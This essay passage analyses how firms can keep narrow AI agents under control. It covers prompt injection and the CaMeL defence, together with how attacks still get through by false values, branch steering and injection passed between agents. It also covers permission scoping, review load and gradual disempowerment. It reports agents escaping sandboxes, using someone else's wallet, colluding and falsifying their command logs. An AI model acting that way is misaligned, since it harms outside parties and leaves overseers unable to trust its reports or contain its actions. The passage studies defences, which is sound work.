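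The dilemma is much less troubling for a firm that only needs software to match invoices, since the software doesn't have to be intelligent if it matches them correctly. The firm can also test how much to limit the software's information by withholding one kind of fact at a time and counting the mistakes.

### Inferring much from little

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* gives the best-known objection to withholding facts. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker, one each second. After a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which form a picture sent from another universe. The next picture arrives ten years later. From a handful of pictures, scientists work out much of the senders' physics, and their descendants eventually get onto the senders' internet and use it to build machines there. This takes humanity half a billion years,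 but only three days pass for the senders, who suspect nothing.

Yudkowsky wants readers to recognise themselves in the slow, trusting senders. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, at least as one hypothesis. But the footage couldn't confirm it, because Einstein's and Newton's predictions for the apple differ by less than one part in a billion, which is too small a difference for any webcam to record.

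He also says the real limit is that one more bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 perfectly informative bits can single out one possibility in about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A bit uncorrelated with a fact reveals nothing about it.

In the story, humanity is a whole civilisation that thinks about 60 billion times faster than its keepers. The objection mostly fails for a clerk of ordinary skill, which has nothing like that advantage. A weaker version still holds, because ordinary skill is enough for some surprising inferences. For example, removing the names from a file doesn't make it anonymous. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans, though Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63%. Roughly 30,000 postcodes, 29,000 possible birth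 dates and two sexes give about 1.7 billion combinations, for a population that was then 248 million.

An AI invoice clerk could similarly infer that an office is closing, without being told, if it handles bills from an insolvency lawyer, a removal company and a firm that prints redundancy letters.

Unlike anyone in the story, a language model has already read the textbooks, so there's little point in withholding general knowledge from it at work. An operator can still withhold particulars, some of which the model can't infer however clever it is. A randomly generated password, for example, is unrelated to anything else the clerk reads. A home address may be harder to keep secret, but Muse could hardly have sent Matt Robb's address to a stranger if Robb hadn't typed it in.

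### Sealed robots and taboo lists

In the 2014 thread, NxGenSentience proposed a detailed version of boxing for robots. Their minds would run on chips whose design nobody could change after manufacture. They would have no radio or network sockets and would be locked against tampering. People could read signals from a robot and track its position, but the robot couldn't access the monitoring or tracking systems. It would also need a fresh power cell from time to time, which people would keep locked up. NxGenSentience hoped to stop robots from secretly banding together and to stop a human-level machine from improving itself further.

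One reply was that anybody who knew how to build a human-level machine would probably know enough to build a more capable one. Another was that a machine on fixed chips could change itself without a chip factory, by writing a copy of itself to run on an ordinary computer. That's a fair objection to the fixed chips, but the machine would still have to reach an ordinary computer, and leaving out the radio and sockets is meant to prevent that.

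Sealing a parcel-sorting robot has few drawbacks, because the robot doesn't need the internet and a technician can update it by cable. Sealing the web-searching agents that shared answers on DSEWiki would have kept them off the wiki, but it would also have stopped them from searching the web.

In a later session of the reading group, *Superintelligence 13*, one commenter proposed something even closer to rlsj's idea. The commenter suggested a list of taboo subjects, including weapons, fire, genetics and computer programming. A filter would monitor everything the machine saw and heard, blur or silence anything on the list, and delete stray memories at night. The commenter accepted that the machine would have limited use but thought it would excel as a service robot. Someone else noticed that the list also banned lying, even though the filter would feed the machine false sights and sounds.

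A more practical problem is that missing facts can make an obedient system dangerous. A service robot whose cameras blur out fire won't notice when the kitchen is burning. An invoice-processing system that hasn't been told about a merger will keep rejecting bills from a supplier that has changed its name. One more fact in the project's settings might have saved Bruno Lemos's database. Anyone who withholds a fact to prevent one kind of harm also has to consider the mistakes the system will make without it.

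### Orders from strangers

rlsj's agitator now usually takes the form of text. An agent reads a document, an email or a web page, and acts on something in it as though it were an order from the operator. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection is so hard to prevent. For years, attackers broke into websites by typing database commands into ordinary forms, which is called SQL injection. Programmers learned to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one passage as an instruction and another as information.

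Developers can make an attack less likely to work by training the model to give the operator's words priority and by putting labels around text from outside. Neither method guarantees that an attack will fail, because the labels are just more text for the model to read and the training only shifts probabilities. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep looking for the other 1%. If each of 300 independent attempts had a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time.

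Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways* describes tests in which researchers at the software company Intuit gave 13 open models ten simulated jobs, each with written rules, and then put them under pressure from hostile users and doctored tool results. The best models scored 0.88 or 0.89, well below 99%, and a few of the smallest scored below 0.40. Larger models weren't reliably better. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests in general tended, if anything, to be slightly worse at keeping to the rules of a job, so a firm can't use a model's refusal of such requests to judge how well it will resist hostile users on the job.

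### Planning without reading

A safer approach is to arrange the work so that the part of the system that decides what to do never reads a stranger's words. Willison proposed a version of this in 2023, with two models. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Swiss university ETH Zurich developed it into a system called CaMeL in 2025. With CaMeL, the invoice clerk would work like this:

1. The operator gives the clerk its usual order about matching and paying invoices.
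2. A planning model reads this order and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that contains every step the clerk may take.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs an amount or an order number from a supplier's email, it passes the email to a reading model that has no tools at all. The reading model fills in the blank.
4. The software records where each value came from. Before it makes a payment or sends a message, it checks the values against rules that the firm has set, such as paying only into accounts on the supplier register. If a value fails the check, the software can block the step or ask a person.

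Suppose a supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the firm's accounts to somebody else. The reading model may be completely fooled, but it can only return an amount and an order number. Whoever wrote the instruction can therefore influence those two values but can't add a forwarding step, because the planning model never sees the email and has already written the program without one.

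The rules in the last step are also necessary. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL with and without them. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one group succeeded on one model. In another task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, and the planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

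CaMeL is one of several designs that work by giving up flexibility. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers whose patterns "explicitly prevent [agents] from solving arbitrary tasks". In effect, an agent that was only assigned a narrow task is now also somewhat restricted by how the system is built. The model is still capable of almost anything, but the program around it limits what it can do during the job.

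### The cost in completed tasks

A fixed plan is a handicap when the work differs from what the planner expected. If the supplier's email says that the invoice has moved to a website, a human clerk would go there, but the CaMeL clerk can do so only if its program already allows for it.

Estimates of how many tasks an agent can complete under CaMeL vary widely. The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks into which researchers can insert attacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67%. CaMeL's designers later reported 77%, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. But *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, found that an adapted version of CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes another rival, also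 found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. Researchers have less reason to tune a competitor's system carefully, so the designers' figures may be closer to the truth. The model used also makes a large difference.

The most useful measurement comes from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks with and without CaMeL's protection. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tests required an exact description of what each tool would return, because the planning model has to write its program without seeing any results. The lower success rates again show that missing context hurts performance, and they measure by how much.

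CaMeL also takes more computing. *CapLite* (2026), which tested small models, reports about 94,000 tokens per task with CaMeL and 28,000 without it. In return, only 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded.

The handicap grows when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model anticipate everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The programs it wrote averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo, and about half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

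### What still gets through

CaMeL stops a stranger from changing the plan, but not from giving false information. An invoice for 40 chairs fails a check against an order for 36, because the order comes from the firm's own database. An electricity bill has no purchase order to check it against. If the email says $900 and the true figure is $600, the $900 goes into the right field and is paid to a registered supplier without breaking any rule.

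*The LLMbda Calculus* discusses a very similar case, in which a user asks an agent to make a payment described in a document. CaMeL's designers excluded such cases from the threats they tried to stop, because the user has asked the agent to trust the document. Four independently built systems had trouble with the same small group of cases, which *The LLMbda Calculus* interprets as a limit of the whole approach. That seems right, because tracking where a number came from can't establish whether it is correct. To check the number, the firm needs another source, such as a meter reading or last year's bills.

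A false value can also change which of the planner's steps the program takes. If the clerk pays matching invoices and passes the rest to staff, a supplier who can make a bad invoice appear to match can get it paid without adding anything to the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. It's especially hard to prevent when the program works by clicking on a screen, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

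Protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Suppose the clerk summarises a supplier's email and sends the summary to a separate payments agent. The payments agent treats the message as an order from its user, so the supplier's words reach a planning model. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL correctly. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, for any such group of agents with a tool that returns untrusted text, some request can cause this problem.

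The repair proposed by Peters-Gill and colleagues sends orders and data between agents separately. In 949 trials per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repair. The repair lowered task success by another 3.2 points in their test of professional tasks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, but the researchers warn against taking much comfort from that, because attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model in larger tests.

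All of this assumes that the operator's order is sound. Tallam and Miller object that a fraudster can deceive the operator into ordering a fraudulent action, and the planning model will then write a program to carry it out.

### Two properties out of three

A simpler rule asks what an agent could do if a stranger did take charge of it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and recommends that an agent have no more than two of them in any one session:

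- It processes inputs that the operator can't trust.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent with all three should not work without supervision. The invoice clerk has all three, because it reads suppliers' emails, searches the firm's records and schedules payments. The firm could accept invoices only through a channel it trusts. It could deny the clerk access to the records, but that would make matching impossible. Or it could have the clerk prepare payments for a person to approve, which is probably the best choice.

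Meta's agent Muse seems to have had all three properties when it sold Robb's keyboard. It read messages from strangers, knew his home address and could write to buyers. Under the rule, Robb would have had to approve the message that gave away his address, but he had already chosen "Allow Always". Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the buyer tried to manipulate the agent. Meta acknowledges that its rule isn't enough to prevent an agent's own mistakes or to deal with excessive privileges, and that a person may confirm a warning without thinking.

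David C of the British cyber security centre thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage with ordinary software that constrains what the system can do. If a firm can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. CaMeL is consistent with this view, since it leaves the reading model just as easy to fool but limits what an attacker can achieve by fooling it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise advises security teams to check on whose behalf an agent is acting, because a valid password doesn't show which actions anyone has authorised.

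### Keeping to familiar conditions

Makers of driverless vehicles limit inputs in a different way. They let the vehicle drive only in stated places and conditions. SAE International, an engineering body, calls these limits the operational design domain. The limits can cover the area, the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the traffic.

Some departures from the domain are easy to detect. The vehicle can compare its position with a map, check the clock, estimate rain or fog from its sensors, and test whether its cameras are working. A condition that nobody thought to list is much harder to detect.

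What happens next depends on the level of automation. At SAE's level 3, the vehicle signals the person in the driver's seat to take over. A driverless taxi, at level 4, has nobody to take over, so it must reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition by itself, usually by slowing down, pulling over and stopping.

Such vehicles can do very well within their domain. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the taxi company Waymo studied the 56.7 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the researchers estimated for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo employees did the comparison, though a journal reviewed it.

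Systems have more trouble at the edge of their domain. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and by its account they passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and so many requests came at once that the staff fell behind. Waiting cars added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service. One supervisor can look after many machines if they get into difficulty at different times, but a power cut affects them all at once.

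Stopping can also be the wrong response. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then pulled over as designed and dragged her about 20 feet.

An invoice clerk has an easier fallback than a car. It can leave an invoice unpaid and tell somebody, and a payment made a day late is seldom a disaster. The firm could define the clerk's operating domain as registered suppliers, amounts below $5,000, a matching purchase order and tools that all respond normally. Ordinary software can check each condition without relying on the model's judgment. Falling back is harder for a coding agent halfway through rebuilding a database, because stopping there may be worse than carrying on.

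Language is also harder to set boundaries around than a road network. There is no complete list of the emails a clerk can handle, and a strange request may come from a registered supplier for an ordinary amount. The domain can exclude only the conditions that somebody listed, so unfamiliar inputs may remain inside it.

### Trouble without an agitator

rlsj thought an agitator the "only likely way" to lose control of a simple worker, but the *Agent Meltdowns* experiment supplied another. Nobody tried to mislead those agents, yet ordinary errors often led them into unsafe or harmful behaviour. Lemos's agent needed only a wrong setting, and the agent that spent someone else's test coins needed only a fee that it couldn't pay.

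Attacks on unprotected agents succeeded in 12.9% of Peters-Gill and colleagues' trials, and never against GPT-5.5, while ordinary errors led to meltdowns in 65% of the runs where they occurred. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the experiments used different tasks and a successful attack had to achieve a particular goal, whereas a meltdown could be any of several kinds of bad behaviour. Still, they give no reason to worry only about attackers. A successful attack may do more damage than a meltdown, because the attacker chooses the target.

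An error message is also an input, and someone could defend rlsj on that ground. If the surrounding software treated errors as the edge of the operating domain, and stopped the agent until a person had looked, it could prevent many meltdowns. A single automatic retry would deal with brief network faults. But stopping the agent in this way is not censorship of contrary ideas. The error message is true, nobody wrote it to cause trouble, and hiding it from the agent while letting the agent continue would only leave it worse informed.

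A second defence is that the harmful influence came earlier, from the training data. Some of the tendency to overreach probably comes from there. But Tice and colleagues' model often chose the worse option after training only on ordinary web text. If the harmful influence is all human writing, excluding it would leave nothing for a model to learn from.

The claim is therefore wrong for today's agents, though rlsj was right that agitators, who can include other agents, are a serious danger. In AISI's exercise, some agents followed instructions that an earlier agent had left online. Blocking strangers' instructions would have helped with those agents, but it wouldn't have stopped the first one.

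For a sorting robot that can't read, rlsj's proposal is close to workable, because an agitator has no text to use and the warehouse can be kept familiar. For a clerk built on a general model, withholding particulars prevents the clerk from leaking them, and separating planning from reading prevents strangers from adding steps. If the clerk has a defined operating domain, unusual cases go to a person before it can improvise. But a clerk may split a large payment to stay under its limit without having read hostile text, learned a secret or met an unusual case. The firm can then stop it only by limiting what it pays out, not what it is told.

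## The argument that narrow workers can be kept under control

A firm that caps what its clerk can pay out doesn't need to know why the clerk might misbehave. Several writers have built a broader argument on this idea, and it is the best defence of rlsj's belief that people can have automated labourers and clerks without risking a loss of control. In its strongest form, it has five premises:

1. A bounded job needs only bounded access.
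2. Bounded access caps the harm that a worker can do.
3. Ordinary management catches most of the harm that is still possible.
4. Operators will keep these limits in place.
5. Bounded workers are useful enough that nobody needs anything freer.

The argument allows for workers that make mistakes or even deceive people. It also doesn't require anyone to understand what goes on inside a model, because people can check its work instead, much as a bank counts its cashiers' tills.

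### Three versions

Firms delegate work to employees, who sometimes pursue their own ends at the firm's expense, and firms have ways to limit the damage. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that many of these methods will also work on AI agents, and that some will work better. An employee needs access to everything his work might require in a week, but a firm can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task, give it only what that task needs, and delete it afterwards. For important decisions, Lee relies on a routine that organisations already use, in which somebody writes a proposal and other people review it before anyone carries it out.

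In *An Outside View of AI Control*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a mostly peaceful future in which software does nearly every job and no single system suddenly leaps ahead of the rest. Most of this software does narrow tasks. It might do them badly, or somebody hostile might take it over, but doing a narrow task extremely well adds little danger, except with weapons. Hanson thinks the danger of a powerful effort in the wrong direction lies mainly in work of wide scope, such as investment, management, law and government, so people should concentrate their controls there. He also expects failures to hurt mainly the people involved, such as someone who goes on bad dates after letting an AI choose them.

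The engineer K. Eric Drexler makes the most ambitious version of this argument, because he applies it to workers that may be far more capable than people. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. Some of them develop new services, so the collection as a whole can learn to do anything a general agent could, but no single system has all the abilities or a broad goal of its own.

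Drexler uses medical research as one example. A single powerful agent ordered to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. In his alternative, one system models cells, another proposes experiments, a third criticises the proposals and a fourth estimates what they would mean for patients. People decide where the money goes and which trials may start. The law often requires this oversight anyway, and Drexler treats it as part of the task.

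### A coding agent that can't reach live data

Suppose an online shop has 200,000 customers and sometimes charges them twice for delivery. The shop gives the repair to a coding agent in the way that Lee recommends:

1. Software starts a fresh copy of the agent in a sandbox that contains a copy of the shop's code and a database of invented customers. The sandbox has no connection to the live database and no password for it.
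2. The agent looks for the fault, changes the code and runs some tests. If it empties the database, it has deleted people who never existed.
3. The agent submits its change as a proposal. Automatic tests check the proposal, and then an experienced developer accepts or rejects it.
4. Release software that the agent can't operate gives the new version to 1% of customers. If errors rise, the shop goes back to the old version.
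5. The shop deletes this copy of the agent.

In such a sandbox, Bruno Lemos's agent could not have emptied anything real. But if the new code contains a fault that wipes customers' addresses, and both the tests and the developer miss it, the shop could still damage about 2,000 records before it notices. The shop can restore the records from a backup.

Lee prefers this arrangement to approving commands one at a time. When he tried Claude Code, he often didn't understand the commands he was supposed to approve, and he soon gave it blanket permission for many of them.

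### How much access a job needs

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that firms settled for giving people access by role, because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out the necessary permissions each time it assigns a job.

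*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a firm can apply the rule. For the invoice clerk, they might work like this:

- Tools: the clerk can see the order database but not the payroll system.
- Steps: it can use the payment tool only after it has found a matching order.
- Details: it can pay only this supplier, and only the amount on the order.
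- Data: the database returns the order it asked for, without the supplier's whole history.
- Delegation: if the clerk gives part of the job to another agent, that agent gets no more access than its part requires.

But people value agents for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and passwords at the start. Developers also can't know in advance what some jobs will involve. "Pay this invoice" implies a short list of permissions, but "find out why the website is slow" could require access to almost any system. Software that derives permissions from the wording of a task may misinterpret an ambiguous request, and someone who tampers with the request may obtain more access than the job needs.

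Agents don't reliably choose the narrowest permission that a task requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing records. It chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automatic check stopped it.

Splitting the work helps with some wide jobs. One copy of an agent can investigate the slow website with read-only permission, and another can make the repair once somebody knows what needs repairing. So a bounded job needs only bounded access, provided people understand the job well enough to define its bounds. rlsj made a similar assumption in 2014, when he wanted to break work into identifiable subtasks.

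### What a limit is worth

A payment limit caps the daily loss, but the total loss also depends on how soon somebody notices. Suppose the clerk can pay out at most $20,000 a day and an accountant checks the books every fifth working day. The clerk can lose the firm up to $100,000 between checks, whatever its reasons. With a check every 20 working days, the maximum rises to $400,000. Leaks of secrets aren't capped this way, because a clerk that can read the whole customer list can leak all of it at once.

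One of Lee's readers objected that a sandbox works only if the agent can't break out of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports several cases from the summer of 2026 in which AI models got past their boundaries and acted on real systems without authorisation. These were ordinary commercial models or close relatives of them, so the objection doesn't depend on superintelligence, which Lee had said he didn't really believe in.

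*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* has a good reply for one type of limit, which is that an agent can't misuse a password nobody has issued, however clever the agent is. This is true if the password doesn't exist anywhere within the agent's reach. But in the June wallet case, nobody had issued the OpenAI model a wallet either, and it found somebody else's. A firm that withholds a password from an agent also has to make sure the agent can't find one elsewhere.

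Limiting each agent separately can also fail to limit what several agents can do together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how the permissions of a firm's different agents may combine. Suppose one agent can add suppliers to the register and the clerk can pay registered suppliers up to $5,000. Neither can send money to a stranger on its own, but together they can. Accountants have long divided such duties between human staff, partly because two people are less likely to agree to a fraud than one person is to commit it. Dividing them between two copies of the same model may not offer the same protection.

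The events of 2026 also count against Hanson's expectation that failures hurt mainly the people involved. Hugging Face hadn't hired the agents that broke into its systems. In another case, several invented people demanded that a maintainer accept their code, and he hadn't hired the agents responsible either. If outsiders bear the losses, operators have less reason to prevent them.

Hanson also expected software for narrow tasks to be quite different from software that decides which tasks to do. He noted that human brains come in a standard size that can do both. The language models that firms now use for clerical work are more like brains in this respect.

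### Reviewing what the workers produce

Even with sandboxes and limits, people still have to check the work agents do, and agents produce a lot of it. The best measurement of how this affects review comes from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging accepts it.

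The company reached the target, but only in the tenth month. By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

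If these percentages have the same baseline as the growth figures, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310 pull requests, about 99 of which had no human review. The number of changes made without human review would have risen about ninefold, even though reviewers were doing more work than before.

Code quality did not drop suddenly. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers who submitted AI-written code were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other firms may see smaller changes.

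Some firms no longer have humans review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gave its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

That may be less reckless than it sounds. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and were asked at some point to approve an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 refused. An automatic check, also an AI model, blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also refused less often as a session went on, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

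Anthropic sells the product with the automatic check, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose, but the result still fits Lee's experience of approving commands. Anthropic also reports that users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action and 39% of the plans that the agent presents, which supports Lee's preferred method. Many users who reject a plan may only have changed their minds about the work. Still, people seem to pay more attention to a proposal than to a stream of small permission requests.

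Lee also argues that review adds little time, because carrying out a decision usually takes much longer. If an AI designs a factory in five minutes and construction takes a year, a week of review lengthens the project by about 2%. The argument holds for factories, but an invoice clerk might need ten seconds to prepare a payment that the bank makes at once, and a two-minute review would then take up 92% of the total time. Most clerical work and much programming are more like the invoice than the factory.

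### What competition does to the limits

In 2024 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that this difference in speed might mean organisations have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions, or risk being outcompeted". Lee quotes this passage. A commenter in the 2014 thread had made a similar argument in reply to rlsj, saying that a society good at reaching agreement might settle for modest robots, but ours would keep researching stronger AI for economic, military or ideological advantage.

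Lee answers that many organisations could already be far more productive if they cut back on oversight, but choose not to. Banks, hospitals and aircraft makers have a lot to lose from a serious mistake, and the people who approve their decisions know they won't be fired for too much oversight.

Drexler argues that competition will push people to let machines make fast decisions, such as guiding missiles and trading shares, because slower rivals lose. It gives them much less reason to hand over slower, strategic decisions, since an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. But fast, narrow decisions can be dangerous on their own, as Knight Capital's router showed.

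Competition will probably weaken the limits where review costs more than the losses it prevents. Suppose an employee paid $30 an hour takes two minutes to review each payment, so each review costs $1. Suppose also that one payment in 10,000 is a deviation and that review always catches it. Review then saves the firm money only if the average deviation would cost it more than $10,000. If the average is $750, the firm spends $1 to prevent an expected loss of 7.5 cents, and a rival that stops reviewing can charge less.

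So Lee is probably right about aircraft, and Bengio and Hinton are probably right about invoices. The firm's calculation also leaves out losses that fall on other people. Even a firm that counts all losses may misjudge a rare disaster it has never seen.

### How organisations set permissions in 2026

Many operators grant far more access than necessary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, of which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. In another firm's analysis of cloud computing, accounts used only 1% of their permissions. These figures mostly reflect habits that firms formed before they had agents, but agents inherit the excess permissions.

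Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests and that 25% of interactive sessions start with those requests switched off. About 62% of users have switched them off at some time or clicked "don't ask again" for the commands that control their computer. By June 2026, almost half of those who ran the program from the command line had written a standing rule to allow such commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command.

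The makers of agents share the responsibility. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares 21 research papers and open-source systems with five commercial agents. Researchers often propose permission rules that ordinary software strictly enforces, but the commercial agents had almost none. Most of the commercial agents let users change or withdraw permissions later, while few of the research systems did. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) also finds that fine-grained permissions are uncommon in practice, though it predicts they will spread.

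In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The company says that business users who adopted it complete about 25% more pull requests. This illustrates the competitive pressure Bengio and Hinton described, since firms get more done when they ask people for approval less often. But if Anthropic's tests are a good guide, the automatic check also blocks more dangerous commands than users did. Competition can therefore reduce human oversight without removing every limit, although the firm then depends on a second model to check the first.

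### A thousand copies

An AI clerk that does 50 tasks a day and deviates once in 10,000 tasks will deviate about once every 200 days. Most employers would be very happy with that. If a firm runs 1,000 equally reliable copies, they will do 50,000 tasks a day and deviate about five times daily, or 1,825 times a year.

Five deviations a day may be manageable if they arrive separately, though someone still has to find them among the false alarms. But the copies run on the same model and often share instructions and tools, so one fault can affect many of them at once. The table shows three patterns that all average five deviations a day.

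| Cause of the deviations | Ordinary day | Bad day | Frequency of bad days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | About 5 | More than 12 | About 1 day in 500 |
| A shared fault that affects 1% of tasks | 0 | 500 | 1 day in 100 |
| A shared fault that affects every task | 0 | 50,000 | 1 day in 10,000 |

If an employee needs half an hour to sort out each deviation, 500 deviations take 250 hours. Past performance gives little warning of bad days. If each day has a 1% chance of being bad, there's a 40% chance that a 90-day trial contains no bad days (0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40) and the clerks look perfect. The daily payment limit also has to apply to all the copies together, because a limit of $20,000 each would allow 1,000 clerks to lose $20 million in a day.

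Drexler's remedy is to have different systems propose, criticise and test, because they are then less likely to share a fault or cover for one another. He thinks deceptive collusion between them would need peculiar and fragile conditions. The July attack on Hugging Face shows how agents can behave without this variety. According to Platformer's summary of an account by Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, the agents communicated on message boards they had made, and some ended their own runs early for the benefit of the group. They also falsified records of the commands they had run.

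All those agents came from one developer, so the attack doesn't refute Drexler's claim about diverse systems. It makes diversity more important, but buyers can't get much of it because nearly all the leading agents depend on three families of models.

### Whether anyone needs a freer worker

Drexler argues that people value AI systems for the services they provide, and that no single service requires every ability. He therefore sees surprisingly weak practical reasons to build a general agent that improves itself. He still expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it, because scientists are curious and many people have long dreamed of it. Comprehensive AI services would make such an agent easier to build, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

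One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* is more sceptical that bounded workers will satisfy the market, since AI companies want agents that solve problems for long periods without human intervention. But an agent can work for long periods without having unlimited freedom. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale with three levels: a system pursues objectives that people set, adapts to changes in its surroundings, or develops its own objectives. The paper opposes only the third level, and only without responsible human oversight. An AI invoice clerk has to adapt when a supplier changes its paperwork, but it doesn't need to develop its own objectives.

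Most of rlsj's workers are like the clerk in this respect. The low-level managers are the exception, because they decide what other workers should do, and Hanson put management among the tasks that need extra control. A person can approve a weekly schedule that an AI proposes. But if the AI manages 1,000 agents whose work changes every minute, the person can approve only the general policy.

### An economy of obedient workers

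Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy even if all five premises are true and every automated worker does its job and stops when told to. This would be a passive loss of control on the largest scale.

They argue that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work, which helps keep them serving people even when nobody is trying to steer them. For example, you can buy coffee because many people earn a living by supplying it, and because you earned the money to pay for it. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

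In a hypothetical town, every firm tells its AI agents to cut costs. Each agent obeys and finds it can do the work of some of the staff. Wages fall across the town, so the shops have fewer customers and begin to cater to whoever still has money. The unions call a strike, but the firms no longer need the strikers. The town council, once funded by taxes on wages, now depends on taxes on the firms' profits and listens to the firms more closely. Nobody ordered this result and few people wanted it, yet none of the agents has failed rlsj's test.

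Kulveit and colleagues say people might stay rich, through shares or payments from the state, while their influence over the economy shrinks. In a more severe outcome, people might struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The process would be hard to stop because firms that kept strict human oversight would be at a disadvantage throughout, and growing economic power could buy political influence. They argue that getting each AI to do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a plausible plan that would.

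Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out how people respond. In them, feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that real people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

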